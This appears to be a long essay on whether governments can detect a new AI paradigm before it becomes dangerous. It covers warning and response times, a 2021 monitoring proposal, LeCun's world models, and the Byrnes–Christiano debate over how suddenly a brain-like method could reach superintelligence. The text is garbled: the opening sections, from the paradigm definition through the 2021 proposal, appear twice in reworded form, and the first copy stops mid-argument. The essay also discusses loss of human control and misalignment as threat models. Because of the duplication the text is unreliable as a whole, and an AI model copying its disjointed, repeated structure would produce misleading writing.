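# Can governments detect a new AI paradigm before it becomes dangerous?

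## What it means to detect a new AI paradigm in time

An AI paradigm is a basic way of building capable AI systems, combining an architecture, a training method and the hardware that runs them. The paradigm behind today's leading systems is the large language model, a very large neural network that learns to predict text and then improves through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions. An earlier paradigm, expert systems, ran on rules that people wrote by hand and dominated the field in the 1980s.

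Governments began to monitor advanced AI closely only when language models were already the leading approach, and their monitoring reflects this. A UK government paper describing the field as of October 2023 took "frontier AI" to mean mainly huge neural networks using the transformer, the architecture on which language models run. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body that evaluates models directly, began its tests the following month, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of results. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) spell out an assumption behind much of this work, that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it. Training at that scale is so expensive that only a few companies do it, and regulators and safety researchers have come to focus mainly on those companies.

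Watching large training runs at a few well-known firms is sensible if dangerous AI comes from those firms and from runs of that kind. But if a university group found a method that needs a hundredth of the computing power, or that runs on a different kind of chip, an institution set up this way would be monitoring the wrong projects, possibly for years.

### What would count as new

Researchers define the current AI paradigm differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines it narrowly as pretraining a large transformer on human-generated data, fine-tuning it in several stages and then freezing its parameters. The report uses "paradigm shift" only for changes such as a completely novel architecture or optimisation procedure. An earlier Google DeepMind document, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines the current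 paradigm much more broadly, as anything that scales up computation and data, uses learning and search to turn them into capability, and gains efficiency from better algorithms. This definition includes many developments that would surprise a government. The document gives two examples of what falls outside it: systems that hardly learn at all and "mind uploading", the emulation of a particular person's mind on a computer.

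Even the tighter definition leaves some cases ambiguous. Genewein and colleagues list world models (internal simulations of how an environment changes in response to actions) both as a possible paradigm shift and as a way the current paradigm may evolve. For someone building a monitoring capacity, it is probably more useful to sort new methods by how much of the existing monitoring would still work on them.

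Most existing monitoring would still work if the new paradigm were a modification to language models, because the developers, the hardware and the basic form of the tests would stay the same. Genewein and colleagues mention much longer working memory, training in interactive environments and continual learning, in which a model goes on learning after its release. Such modifications can still weaken monitoring. Goemans and colleagues point out that tests before release are a useful guide to a model in use because today's models are largely static. A model that kept learning could pass the tests and then drift into unsafe behaviour. Goemans and colleagues also cite a technique for combining many attempts at an answer, which let a small Qwen model perform on a par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini without anyone training a bigger model.

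A hybrid system combines a language model with another component. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), for example, proposes replacing one giant model with an ecosystem of small expert models, each working with a knowledge graph (a store of facts as linked entities). A government monitoring such a system would recognise the language model and might well test it, but the new capability would come from the other component or from the combination.

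A replacement would not be based on language models. Genewein and colleagues speculate about spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as brain cells do, and about neuromorphic or analog hardware to run them. Counting conventional AI chips would reveal little about such a system, and its developers might not be on anyone's list of groups to monitor.

Of the three, the hybrid seems most likely to take a government by surprise, judging by a report that the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security published in April 2026. According to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*, the centre identified 15 emerging approaches and expected future gains to come from combining them rather than from a single breakthrough. It also warned that newer approaches may look worse than existing systems for a while, because developers have optimised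 the existing ones so heavily. An observer who dismisses a young method because it loses to the best current language model could therefore mistake a temporary disadvantage for a lasting one.

### What would count as dangerous

"Dangerous" here covers serious cyber or biological misuse, loss of control, and rapid automated AI research. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* lists five priority threats that the institute named in September 2026: cyberattacks, democratic instability, AI misalignment, loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. Misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) matters here mostly as a route to loss of control. Democratic instability is a real worry, but it is left out because it builds up gradually, with no obvious moment when a capability first exists, which makes a warning hard to time.

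Loss of control needs a definition that does not depend on science fiction. NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* quotes a serviceable one from the institute, which says that people have meaningful control only if they can assess the evidence, challenge the options and enforce an alternative. Automated AI research harms nobody directly, but it is included because it may bring the other dangers much sooner than past progress would suggest. This could happen when AI systems help to design better AI systems, which then help with the next round.

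None of these dangers requires a system as intelligent as a person. A program that was very good at designing pathogens would be dangerous even if it could not hold a conversation, while the ability to beat every human at chess would not make a program dangerous.

### Five steps and two lengths of time

Detecting a new AI paradigm in time takes five steps. Someone first has to collect papers, code, records of purchases and anything else that might carry a sign of it. Someone then has to sift this material, because most early signs are weak signals that could equally be noise. The third step is to verify that the claimed capability is real and that it matters, and the fourth is to warn someone with the power to act. The last is to act, by testing, securing or restricting the system, or by preparing defences. Different people in different offices usually do these jobs, and a delay at any step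 delays every step after it.

Two quantities decide whether all this happens soon enough. Warning time, W, runs from the first sign that an outsider could observe to the first dangerous capability. It starts when the sign becomes observable, even if nobody is looking. Response time, R, is what the government needs:

R = detection lag + verification + decision and action

The detection lag is the time spent observing and sifting, and the last term is the time spent warning and acting. Detection is timely only if W exceeds R.

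Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a new method gives its first public sign 24 months before anyone can use it to do serious harm, so W = 24. The government takes 6 months to notice the sign, 4 to verify it and 9 to decide and act, so R = 6 + 4 + 9 = 19, and it finishes with 5 months to spare. If the warning time were only 12 months and the government took just as long, it would finish 7 months late.

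In the second case, even perfect surveillance, with a detection lag of zero, would only reduce R to 13 months, which is still a month too late. Skipping verification instead would reduce R to 15 months, and the government would act on every false alarm. On these numbers, better surveillance is not enough by itself, and the 9 months of deciding and acting have to shrink too. Real numbers could lead to a different conclusion, but discussions of early warning tend to concentrate on detection lag, and this arithmetic doesn't justify giving it special attention.

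Nobody knows W until afterwards, and past breakthroughs are the main guide to its likely length. A government can measure R by running exercises, but it has to plan for a range of possible values of W. Suppose, again only for illustration, that W is equally likely to be 6, 12, 24 or 36 months. A government with R = 19 months is in time in two of the four cases, and cutting R to 11 months raises that to three. No plausible cut would be enough in the 6-month case, where only protection already in place would help.

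W can also change without any change in the technology. Because its start depends on what an outsider could observe, secrecy shortens it and a duty to report lengthens it. Automated research shortens it by bringing its end forward. Horton reports that the Turing centre expected such automation to multiply the number of research avenues people pursue at once and to speed up breakthroughs. Cabinet committees are unlikely to speed up in a comparable way.

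### A proposal from 2021

The idea that governments should monitor AI themselves predates the current excitement. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed a standing public capacity to measure AI repeatedly over time. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, now one of the leading AI developers. They argued that governments learned about AI mostly by convening experts when something came up, which was slow and required somebody to know already what to ask the experts about.

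They wanted governments to track both the AI systems already in use and the development of new capabilities. For systems in use, governments would measure how well they perform, whether they are biased or fragile, and what harm they cause. For new capabilities, which matter more here, governments would count publications to see which subfields were attracting attention, follow scores on standard benchmarks, read individual papers for breakthroughs, and monitor computing power, datasets, funding and networks of researchers. They would also pick a few especially concerning fields, such as software that attacks or defends other software, and assess how mature the technology was in each.

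Whittlestone and Clark saw early warning as one of several uses for government monitoring of AI, alongside checking compliance and steering research funds. In their main example, they argued that language models with more computing power behind them have more potential for both benefit and harm, so a government that monitors where large amounts of computing power are in use will know early who is likely to build highly capable systems. This is good advice for language models, but it would give almost no warning of a method that needs little computing power.

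More generally, Whittlestone and Clark argued that the technologies that matter most will grow out of research that is already attracting attention and making progress, so they "will not come from nowhere". A government can monitor both the attention and the progress. Whittlestone and Clark observed that the AI technologies then affecting society had been in research and development for well over a decade. They also pointed to scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's training resources and its performance, as a sign that some future progress is predictable.

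The first argument seems right to me in its history and weaker as a guide to what to do.

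## What it means to detect a new AI paradigm in time

An AI paradigm is a basic way of building capable AI systems that combines an architecture, a training method and the hardware to run them. The paradigm behind today's leading systems is the large language model, a very large neural network that learns to predict text and then improves through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions. Expert systems, which ran on rules that people wrote by hand, were a prominent earlier paradigm in the 1980s.

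Governments began to monitor advanced AI closely only when language models were already ahead, and what they monitor reflects this. In a paper describing the field as of October 2023, the UK government took "frontier AI" to mean mainly huge neural networks using the transformer, the architecture behind language models. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body that evaluates models directly, began testing the following month, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of results. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that much AI governance assumes a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it. Large-scale training costs so much that only a few companies do it, so regulators and safety researchers focus mainly on those companies.

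Monitoring large training runs at a few well-known firms is sensible if dangerous AI comes from those firms and from runs of that size. But if a university group found a method that needs a hundredth of the computing power, or that runs on a different kind of chip, the monitoring institution would be looking in the wrong place, possibly for years.

### What would count as new

Researchers define the current paradigm in quite different ways. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines it narrowly, as one in which developers pretrain a large transformer on human-generated data, fine-tune it in several stages and then freeze its parameters. The report reserves "paradigm shift" for changes such as a completely novel architecture or optimisation procedure. An earlier Google DeepMind document, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*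 (2025), defines the paradigm much more broadly, as approaches that scale up computation and data, use learning and search to turn them into capability, and gain efficiency from better algorithms. Its two examples of something outside the paradigm are systems that hardly learn at all and "mind uploading", the emulation of a person's mind on a computer. Under this broader definition, many developments that would surprise a government would still fall within the current paradigm.

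Even the tight definition doesn't clearly separate a new paradigm from a change within the current one. Genewein and colleagues list world models (internal simulations of how an environment changes in response to actions) both as a possible paradigm shift and as a way the current paradigm may evolve. People building a monitoring capacity would probably find it more useful to sort new methods by how much of the existing monitoring would still work on them.

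Most existing monitoring would still work if the new paradigm were a modification to language models, because the developers, the hardware and the basic form of the tests would stay the same. Genewein and colleagues mention modifications such as much longer working memory, training in interactive environments and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release. Such changes can still make monitoring less effective. Goemans and colleagues point out that today's models are largely static; a model that kept learning could pass its tests and drift into unsafe behaviour afterwards. They also cite a technique that spends more computation on each answer, which let a small Qwen model perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini without anyone having to train a bigger model.

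A hybrid combines a language model with another component. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes combining an ecosystem of small expert models with knowledge graphs (stores of facts as linked entities), in place of one giant model. Watchers would recognise one component of a hybrid and might well test it, but the new capability could come from the other component or from the combination.

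A replacement paradigm would not build on language models. Genewein and colleagues speculate about spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as brain cells do, and neuromorphic or analog hardware. Counting conventional AI chips would reveal little about such a system, and perhaps no one would be monitoring its developers.

Hybrids may turn out to be the most common case. According to *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026), the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security identified 15 emerging approaches in an April 2026 study and expected future gains to come from combining them rather than from a single breakthrough. The centre also warned that the dominance of current methods, which developers keep optimising heavily, may temporarily hide the potential of newer ones. Someone monitoring AI who dismisses a young method because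 it performs worse than the best current language model could miss that potential.

### What would count as dangerous

"Dangerous" here covers serious cyber or biological misuse, loss of control, and rapid automated AI research. Other lists are longer. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* reports that the institute named five priority threats in September 2026: cyberattacks, democratic instability, AI misalignment, loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. Misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) matters here mostly because it can lead to loss of control. Democratic instability is a real worry, but it is hard to time a warning against it because it builds up gradually, with no obvious moment when a capability first exists.

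The institute has a workable definition of loss of control that does not depend on science fiction. Under this definition, quoted in NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years*, people have meaningful control only if they have a reliable basis for assessing the evidence, challenging the options and enforcing an alternative. Automated AI research harms nobody directly, but it is on the list because it could bring the other dangers much sooner than past progress would suggest, as AI systems help to design better AI systems, which then help to design the next ones.

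A system does not have to be as intelligent as a person to qualify. A program that was very good at designing pathogens would qualify even if it could not hold a conversation, whereas being able to beat every human at chess would not be enough.

### Five steps and two lengths of time

Detecting a new AI paradigm in time takes five steps. The first is to observe, by collecting papers, code, purchase records and anything else that might contain a sign. The second is to sift what was collected, because most early signs are weak signals, ambiguous enough that they could be noise. The third is to verify that the claimed capability is real and that it matters. The fourth is to warn someone who has the power to respond, and the fifth is to act, by testing the system, securing it, restricting it or preparing defences. Different offices may well handle these steps, and a delay at any step delays all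 the later ones.

Two quantities decide whether all this happens soon enough. Warning time, W, runs from the first sign that an outsider could observe to the first dangerous capability. It starts when the sign becomes observable, even if nobody is looking. Response time, R, is what the government needs:

R = detection lag + verification + decision and action

The detection lag is the time spent observing and sifting, and the last term is the time spent warning and acting. Detection is timely only if W exceeds R.

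In an example with illustrative numbers, the first public sign of a new method appears 24 months before anyone can use it to do serious harm, so W = 24. The government takes 6 months to notice the sign, 4 to verify it and 9 to decide and act, so R = 6 + 4 + 9 = 19, and it finishes with 5 months to spare. If the warning time were only 12 months, the same government would finish 7 months late.

Even with perfect surveillance, the government with 12 months would respond a month late, because cutting the detection lag to zero only brings R down to 13 months. Skipping verification instead would bring R down to 15 months, and the government would also act on every false alarm. On these numbers, no improvement in surveillance is enough by itself, and the 9 months of deciding and acting have to shrink too. The real numbers could differ, but this arithmetic gives no special reason to treat early warning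 as a surveillance problem.

Nobody knows W until afterwards, and past breakthroughs are the main guide to its likely length. A government can estimate R by running exercises, but it has to plan for a range of values of W. Suppose, again for illustration, that 6, 12, 24 and 36 months are equally likely. A government with R = 19 months would respond in time in two of the four cases. Cutting R to 11 months would raise that to three. If the warning is only 6 months, the government will mostly have to rely on protections already in place.

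W can also change without any change in the technology. It starts from what an outsider could observe, so secrecy shortens it and a duty to report can lengthen it. Automated research also shortens W by making the danger arrive sooner, and cabinet committees are unlikely to speed up in a comparable way. Horton reports that the Turing centre saw such automation as a way to pursue many more research avenues at once and so accelerate breakthroughs.

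### A proposal from 2021

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments monitor AI themselves, with a standing public capacity to measure it repeatedly over time. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, now a leading AI developer. They argued that governments' existing ways of learning about AI, such as convening experts, were too slow and ad hoc, and often required someone to know already which topics the experts should discuss.

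They wanted governments to track how well AI systems already in use perform, whether they are biased or fragile, and what harm they cause. More important here, they also wanted governments to track new capabilities. Officials would count publications to see which subfields were attracting attention, follow scores on standard benchmarks, read individual papers for breakthroughs, and monitor the computing power, datasets, funding and networks of researchers that feed into research. They would also assess how mature the technology was in a few fields of special concern, such as software that attacks or defends other software.

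Whittlestone and Clark had several uses in mind for monitoring, including early warning, checking compliance and steering research funds. Their leading example concerns language models. They argued that a language model's potential for both benefit and harm grows with the computing power put into it, so a government that monitors where people are using large amounts of computing power may learn early who is likely to build highly capable systems. This is good advice about language models, but it is close to useless for detecting a method whose appeal is that it needs little computing power.

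More generally, Whittlestone and Clark argued that the technologies that most affect society "will not come from nowhere". They will grow out of research that is already attracting attention and making progress, and a government can watch both. As evidence, Whittlestone and Clark observed that the AI technologies then affecting society had been in research and development for well over a decade. They also pointed to scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's training resources and its performance, as a sign that some future progress is predictable.

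The history is persuasive, but an official can't use it to identify which of many lines of research to worry about. Whittlestone and Clark cite publication counts showing that robotics and machine learning grew fastest between 2015 and 2020, and that computer vision made up 31.7% of AI preprints in 2020. Neither figure singles out language models, which would soon dominate the field. The papers on scaling laws, which Whittlestone and Clark also cite, did point to language models, so someone reading the public research could have found a sign that someone counting papers might have missed. Scaling laws are less useful for detecting a new paradigm, because they describe methods that people have already scaled.

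Genewein and colleagues call it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts. This is compatible with the 2021 claim, because a government can notice a new method once it exists without having foreseen it. But the government must be able to see the method, and Whittlestone and Clark explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal work. Their scheme would therefore detect only what a diligent customer or reader could find.

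### Whether language models will be enough

If language models reach every dangerous capability first, governments that monitor their developers will catch most of what matters. Researchers disagree about how far these models can go. The best-known doubter is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in November 2025 and founded the start-up AMI. He accepts that language models are becoming really good at writing code, but he told Wired that "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). He has raised $1.03 billion for an alternative centred on world models.

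One of LeCun's arguments that training on text alone will never reach human level compares a model's training data with what a child sees, as 杨 (2026) reports for the Chinese site DoNews in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word) at about three bytes each. That comes to roughly 100 terabytes, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes. The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because each second of vision mostly repeats the one before. Leading developers also rely less heavily on raw text than they used to. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, often with synthetic reinforcement-learning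 tasks, have started to use more computing power than general pretraining.

His other argument is that language models cannot predict the consequences of an action, and cannot plan by searching through possible actions. He would still use them as part of a hybrid system. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI* describes a design in which a language model handles language, code and mathematics, a world model predicts the results of actions, and a third layer chooses among those actions under safety constraints. The evidence for this approach is still limited. In the test 鉅亨網 presents as most representative, a model with 15 million parameters succeeded 96% of the time on Push-T, a simple block-pushing task. LeCun expects the need for a paradigm shift to be obvious to everyone by early 2027, but he does not expect the solution to be obvious by then.

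Others partly agree with him. Genewein and colleagues describe a "relatively broad consensus" that the current approach is insufficient for human-level artificial general intelligence, but they expect many of the missing pieces to come from modifications that a large community is already working on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues more firmly that the current paradigm will continue, citing its record, its head start in money and expertise, and the absence of a close competitor. It also concedes that rising costs give people a reason to look for something cheaper.

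The record has become stronger since then. Genewein and colleagues list recent feats by AI systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, complete with draft patches. Anyone who assumes that language models are about to stall has to account for these results. LeCun can reply that they are all in mathematics and code, where he grants that language models do well. But hacking also relies on code, so language models could still become dangerous first, even if he is entirely right about human-level intelligence.

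The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves open whether computing power, data or algorithms will constrain progress, which seems the right position for a planner. Detection is central if LeCun is right, because the decisive advance may well come from outside the methods that governments now know how to test. It matters less if he is wrong, but somebody could still find a new method, perhaps with the help of language models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that many of the plans in its safety programme would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm emerged.

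## Where a new paradigm could start and how much warning it would give

If a different kind of AI appears, it will probably come from a frontier developer (one of the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models), a small firm, a university group or a group in another country. The work will start with an idea and some small experiments. Someone then usually has to spend a lot of money scaling the method up to find out whether it still works in a large system, and anything dangerous tends to come after that. How much an outsider could see depends heavily on who is doing the work and what stage it has reached.

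| Origin | Idea and small experiments | Scaling up | Dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Nothing, unless the company publishes | Little, since one large training run looks much like another | A release or a disclosure, perhaps after months of internal use |
| Small firm | The founders' earlier papers, and whom they hire | Fundraising, and orders for chips or cloud computing | A demonstration or a product, or nothing if the firm stays quiet |
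| University group | Papers, talks and code | Authors leaving for industry, or a partnership with a company that has the chips | Probably somebody else's system by now, or public code if the method is cheap to run |
| Foreign group | As for a firm or university at home, if somebody reads the language | Chip purchases and new data centres, which are harder to check from abroad | A release, or whatever intelligence services pick up |

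University groups are the easiest to monitor at the start, because academics build careers by publishing. If the method needs a large cluster of chips, a university group would struggle to develop it fully, so the idea will tend to move to a company before it becomes dangerous.

A frontier developer, by contrast, can try an idea internally and then scale it up on chips it already has, though governments at least know whom to ask. A small firm may also start out quietly, but it has to raise money before it can scale, and word tends to spread among investors. The foreign group is one of the other three types based abroad. Distance can make it harder to follow, but a foreign university that publishes in English may well be easier to follow than a secretive domestic start-up.

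All of this assumes that a new paradigm would need a visible scale-up before it became dangerous. If a few chips are enough to build a dangerous system, the scale-up column of the table is empty, and outsiders lose most of the signs that would reveal a small firm or a foreign group. Much of the disagreement about warning time is about whether a dangerous system would need that scale-up.

### The case for almost no warning

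In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects a small group working on a new paradigm to develop superintelligence with "essentially no warning". He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain.

He believes, but does not argue, that language models will never get there. His evidence that something else could is the human brain. On his account, the cortex runs more or less a single learning algorithm across about 100 million similar units, starting from random settings and learning everything else. The design of the whole brain is compact enough to fit in the genome. People with that same design later invented farming, computers and rockets, though their ancestors on the savannah needed none of these. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence"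 which AI researchers have not yet found.

Byrnes also guesses that training a human-level system of this kind from scratch would take about one consumer gaming card. Elsewhere in the post he gives a looser figure, a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². An H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten H100s, roughly the number Byrnes expects such researchers to use, would finish in about 23 days at full speed. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could do the training once they knew the method, and that tracking them all would be nearly impossible.

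Byrnes's low estimate of the remaining research effort shortens the warning more than any of his other premises. Once the new method does anything that looks impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take "maybe 0–30 person-years" of work. At the top of that range, fifteen people could do it in two years. He reads *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built around language models, as implying millions of person-years for the same stretch. He expects the new method to get there in zero to two years, where zero would mean that a single training run passed both "clearly relevant" and "superintelligent" within about a week.

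Byrnes expects little warning because a brain-like system would become useful only late in its development. Language models become useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so for most of its development it would be worse than a language model at everything people care about, and few people would fund it or use it. Byrnes argues that any obstacle that could stop such a system from reaching superintelligence would also have stopped it from becoming useful, so researchers would already have solved the hard problems by the time anyone was impressed. He compares this to AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human was hard, but going well beyond it took very little extra work.

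This scenario would give some warning, because Byrnes expects the researchers to publish toy models and code all along, possibly for years. But these would be among thousands of papers with modest results, and nobody could tell which ones mattered until the last two years, or the last week. Nearly all of the warning time would pass before a government detected the new paradigm.

The brain is good evidence that a very efficient learning algorithm can exist, but much weaker evidence for Byrnes's estimate of 0–30 person-years, because nobody knows how research on an undiscovered method would go. Byrnes himself qualifies the estimate with "I dunno". He also expects the new paradigm to take "probably 5 to 25 years" to arrive, so his argument is about how sudden the change will be rather than how soon.

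### The case that weaker versions come first

Paul Christiano made the best-known argument on the other side in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of something before the thing itself, because the worse version is easier to work out how to build. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, bringing almost the same economic growth and military capabilities. So well before the final system, there would be very valuable products, with investors behind them and competitors copying them, and a government would find this hard to miss.

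Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which is slow only by comparison with a fast takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

The history of algorithms mostly supports him. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a 2013 comparison by the researcher Katja Grace of several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth on a scale of years, and that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Grace warned that these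 fields were probably not typical, since people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast. All of them also had an agreed way to measure progress, which a new paradigm may lack at first.

Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely arrive as sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made many years earlier. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Of these, only nuclear chain reactions are much of a precedent for something dangerous.

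The most detailed reply to him is the first comment under his post, and it doesn't assume that language models alone will reach superintelligence. The commenter expects researchers to have an inefficient version of any brain-like method before they have an efficient one, and to combine it with language models to get results sooner. People with large clusters could make the inefficient version work by using more compute. The commenter therefore expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with far more chips would train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

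The commenter also doubts that a simple core means quick development. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but getting from there to today's systems still took many years. Chess and Go programs also took years to pass through the range of human ability. The commenter estimates that a system like AlphaZero, properly tuned at each size, would need 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one. Both sides therefore use AlphaZero as evidence, and which side it supports depends on whether a factor of 300 counts as a small step, as it would for a company with a hundred thousand chips but not for a team with ten.

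Byrnes asks those who expect gradual progress to name the bottleneck. If progress from "impressive" to "superhuman" is going to be slow, some specific problem has to be slow to fix, and he can't see what it would be. The commenter answers that the bottleneck is efficiency. The first versions might need a thousand times more computing power than a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while.

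Byrnes's argument therefore holds only if partial versions of the new method are nearly worthless, so that nobody outside the field has a reason to look. For the continuity argument to hold, partial versions must do something that people will pay for, even though language models already do a lot. Investors sometimes fund a method before it has impressive results. Yann LeCun's start-up raised over a billion dollars for world models when the best-known results from world models were in tasks like pushing a block. That is some evidence for continuity, though LeCun was already famous and an unknown team would probably have had a harder time.

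Even if the continuity argument is right, the warning may be too short, because "more than a year" could be less than the 19 months that the illustrative government in the previous section took to respond. Economic output is also a poor warning sign, because a program that was good only at designing pathogens could become dangerous without adding to it.

### What past innovations cost

Neither side can test its premise on a method that nobody has invented, but the innovations behind language models are on record, so we can at least estimate how much computing power it took to develop them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this for 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation,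 he used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

Developing the transformer itself took little compute. Its inventors trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight graphics processors, and all the experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single H100 at full speed could repeat them in about eleven hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations, although some needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

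Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a strict cap on computing power. About half would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the computing power that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The same is true of a limit of eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server. He concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

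For detection, this means that the first stage of a new paradigm could take place almost anywhere. Of the six innovations that Barnett prints as examples, the transformer came from Google and a technique called ZeRO from Microsoft, while the other four came from university groups. No one monitoring large training runs would have noticed any of them at the time. (They could all have read the papers, of course.)

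The result has limitations. Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, and failed attempts may have used much more computing power. He looked at the paper that introduced each innovation, not at later work confirming that it worked at scale, and his data exclude innovations that companies kept secret. Computing requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used more than negligible computing power, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and the hardware by about 2.1, while computing power per dollar improved by only about 1.3. If those trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, which few universities can provide. Finally, 35 of the 36 innovations are best described as improvements within a paradigm or tools for running it, so only the transformer offers much evidence about how a paradigm starts.

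Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made the pretraining of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated where that gain came from. The MIT group took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the innovations they tested, including the move to the transformer itself, together improved it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7.

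That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they ran a second set of experiments at different sizes. They compared the modern transformer with a version without improvements made after 2017, and with an LSTM, the type of network researchers commonly used for text before the transformer. The models were tiny by current standards, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The two transformers improved with computing power at almost the same rate, but the LSTM improved more slowly, so the transformer's advantage grew with size. It was 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target and 29-fold at a harder one. They estimated it at about 77-fold at the scale of large models in 2017.

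The pattern follows from how quickly each model's error falls as computing power grows. Suppose that the LSTM's error, above some floor that no model can beat, falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is computing power, and the transformer's falls in proportion to C^(−b), with b larger than a. The transformer then needs only C/f(C) to match an LSTM trained with C, where the gain f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If a/b were 0.75 (an invented value), a 10,000-fold increase in computing power would multiply the transformer's advantage by ten without any new discovery.

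Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to the scale of 2023 and attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and this too matters more at large scale. Smaller gains contribute about 2.6, which brings the total to 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. The estimate extrapolates from very small models to ones that need about a million times more computing power, and the researchers acknowledge that it is sensitive to how well they tuned the LSTM. The total is also short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

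A transformative method may therefore look unremarkable in a university laboratory, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. Even a specialist who read the paper introducing such a method as soon as it came out might have no reason to raise an alarm. But somebody has to spend heavily before the method becomes powerful, or before anyone knows that it could, and that spending leaves traces. GPT-4's training took about 500,000 times as many operations as all the experiments in the transformer paper. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that computing power makes up a large fraction of frontier laboratories' costs, and they pay for it because more of it has reliably brought more capability.

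If a new paradigm resembles the transformer, it will be nearly invisible at first but hard to hide later, at least for an organisation that doesn't already own a large cluster. Organisations that follow will be harder to detect because they will need less computing power. Hernandez and Brown found that the computing power needed to match a landmark 2012 image-recognition network fell 44-fold by 2019. At that rate, a system that first required 1,000 chips would require about 23 seven years later.

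Byrnes would not accept the comparison. In a later post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he cites three separate estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halves every six to eight months. He considers the usual account, that a long tail of improvements adds up to enormous gains over many years, somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to language models' reliance on data and computing power, which a brain-like method would not share. Data on language models can't settle whether a brain-like method would differ in this way. But Gundlach and colleagues show that the last big change of architecture needed scale to produce its gains, and that is a better starting point for a planner than a guess about the brain.

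### How long the last two shifts took

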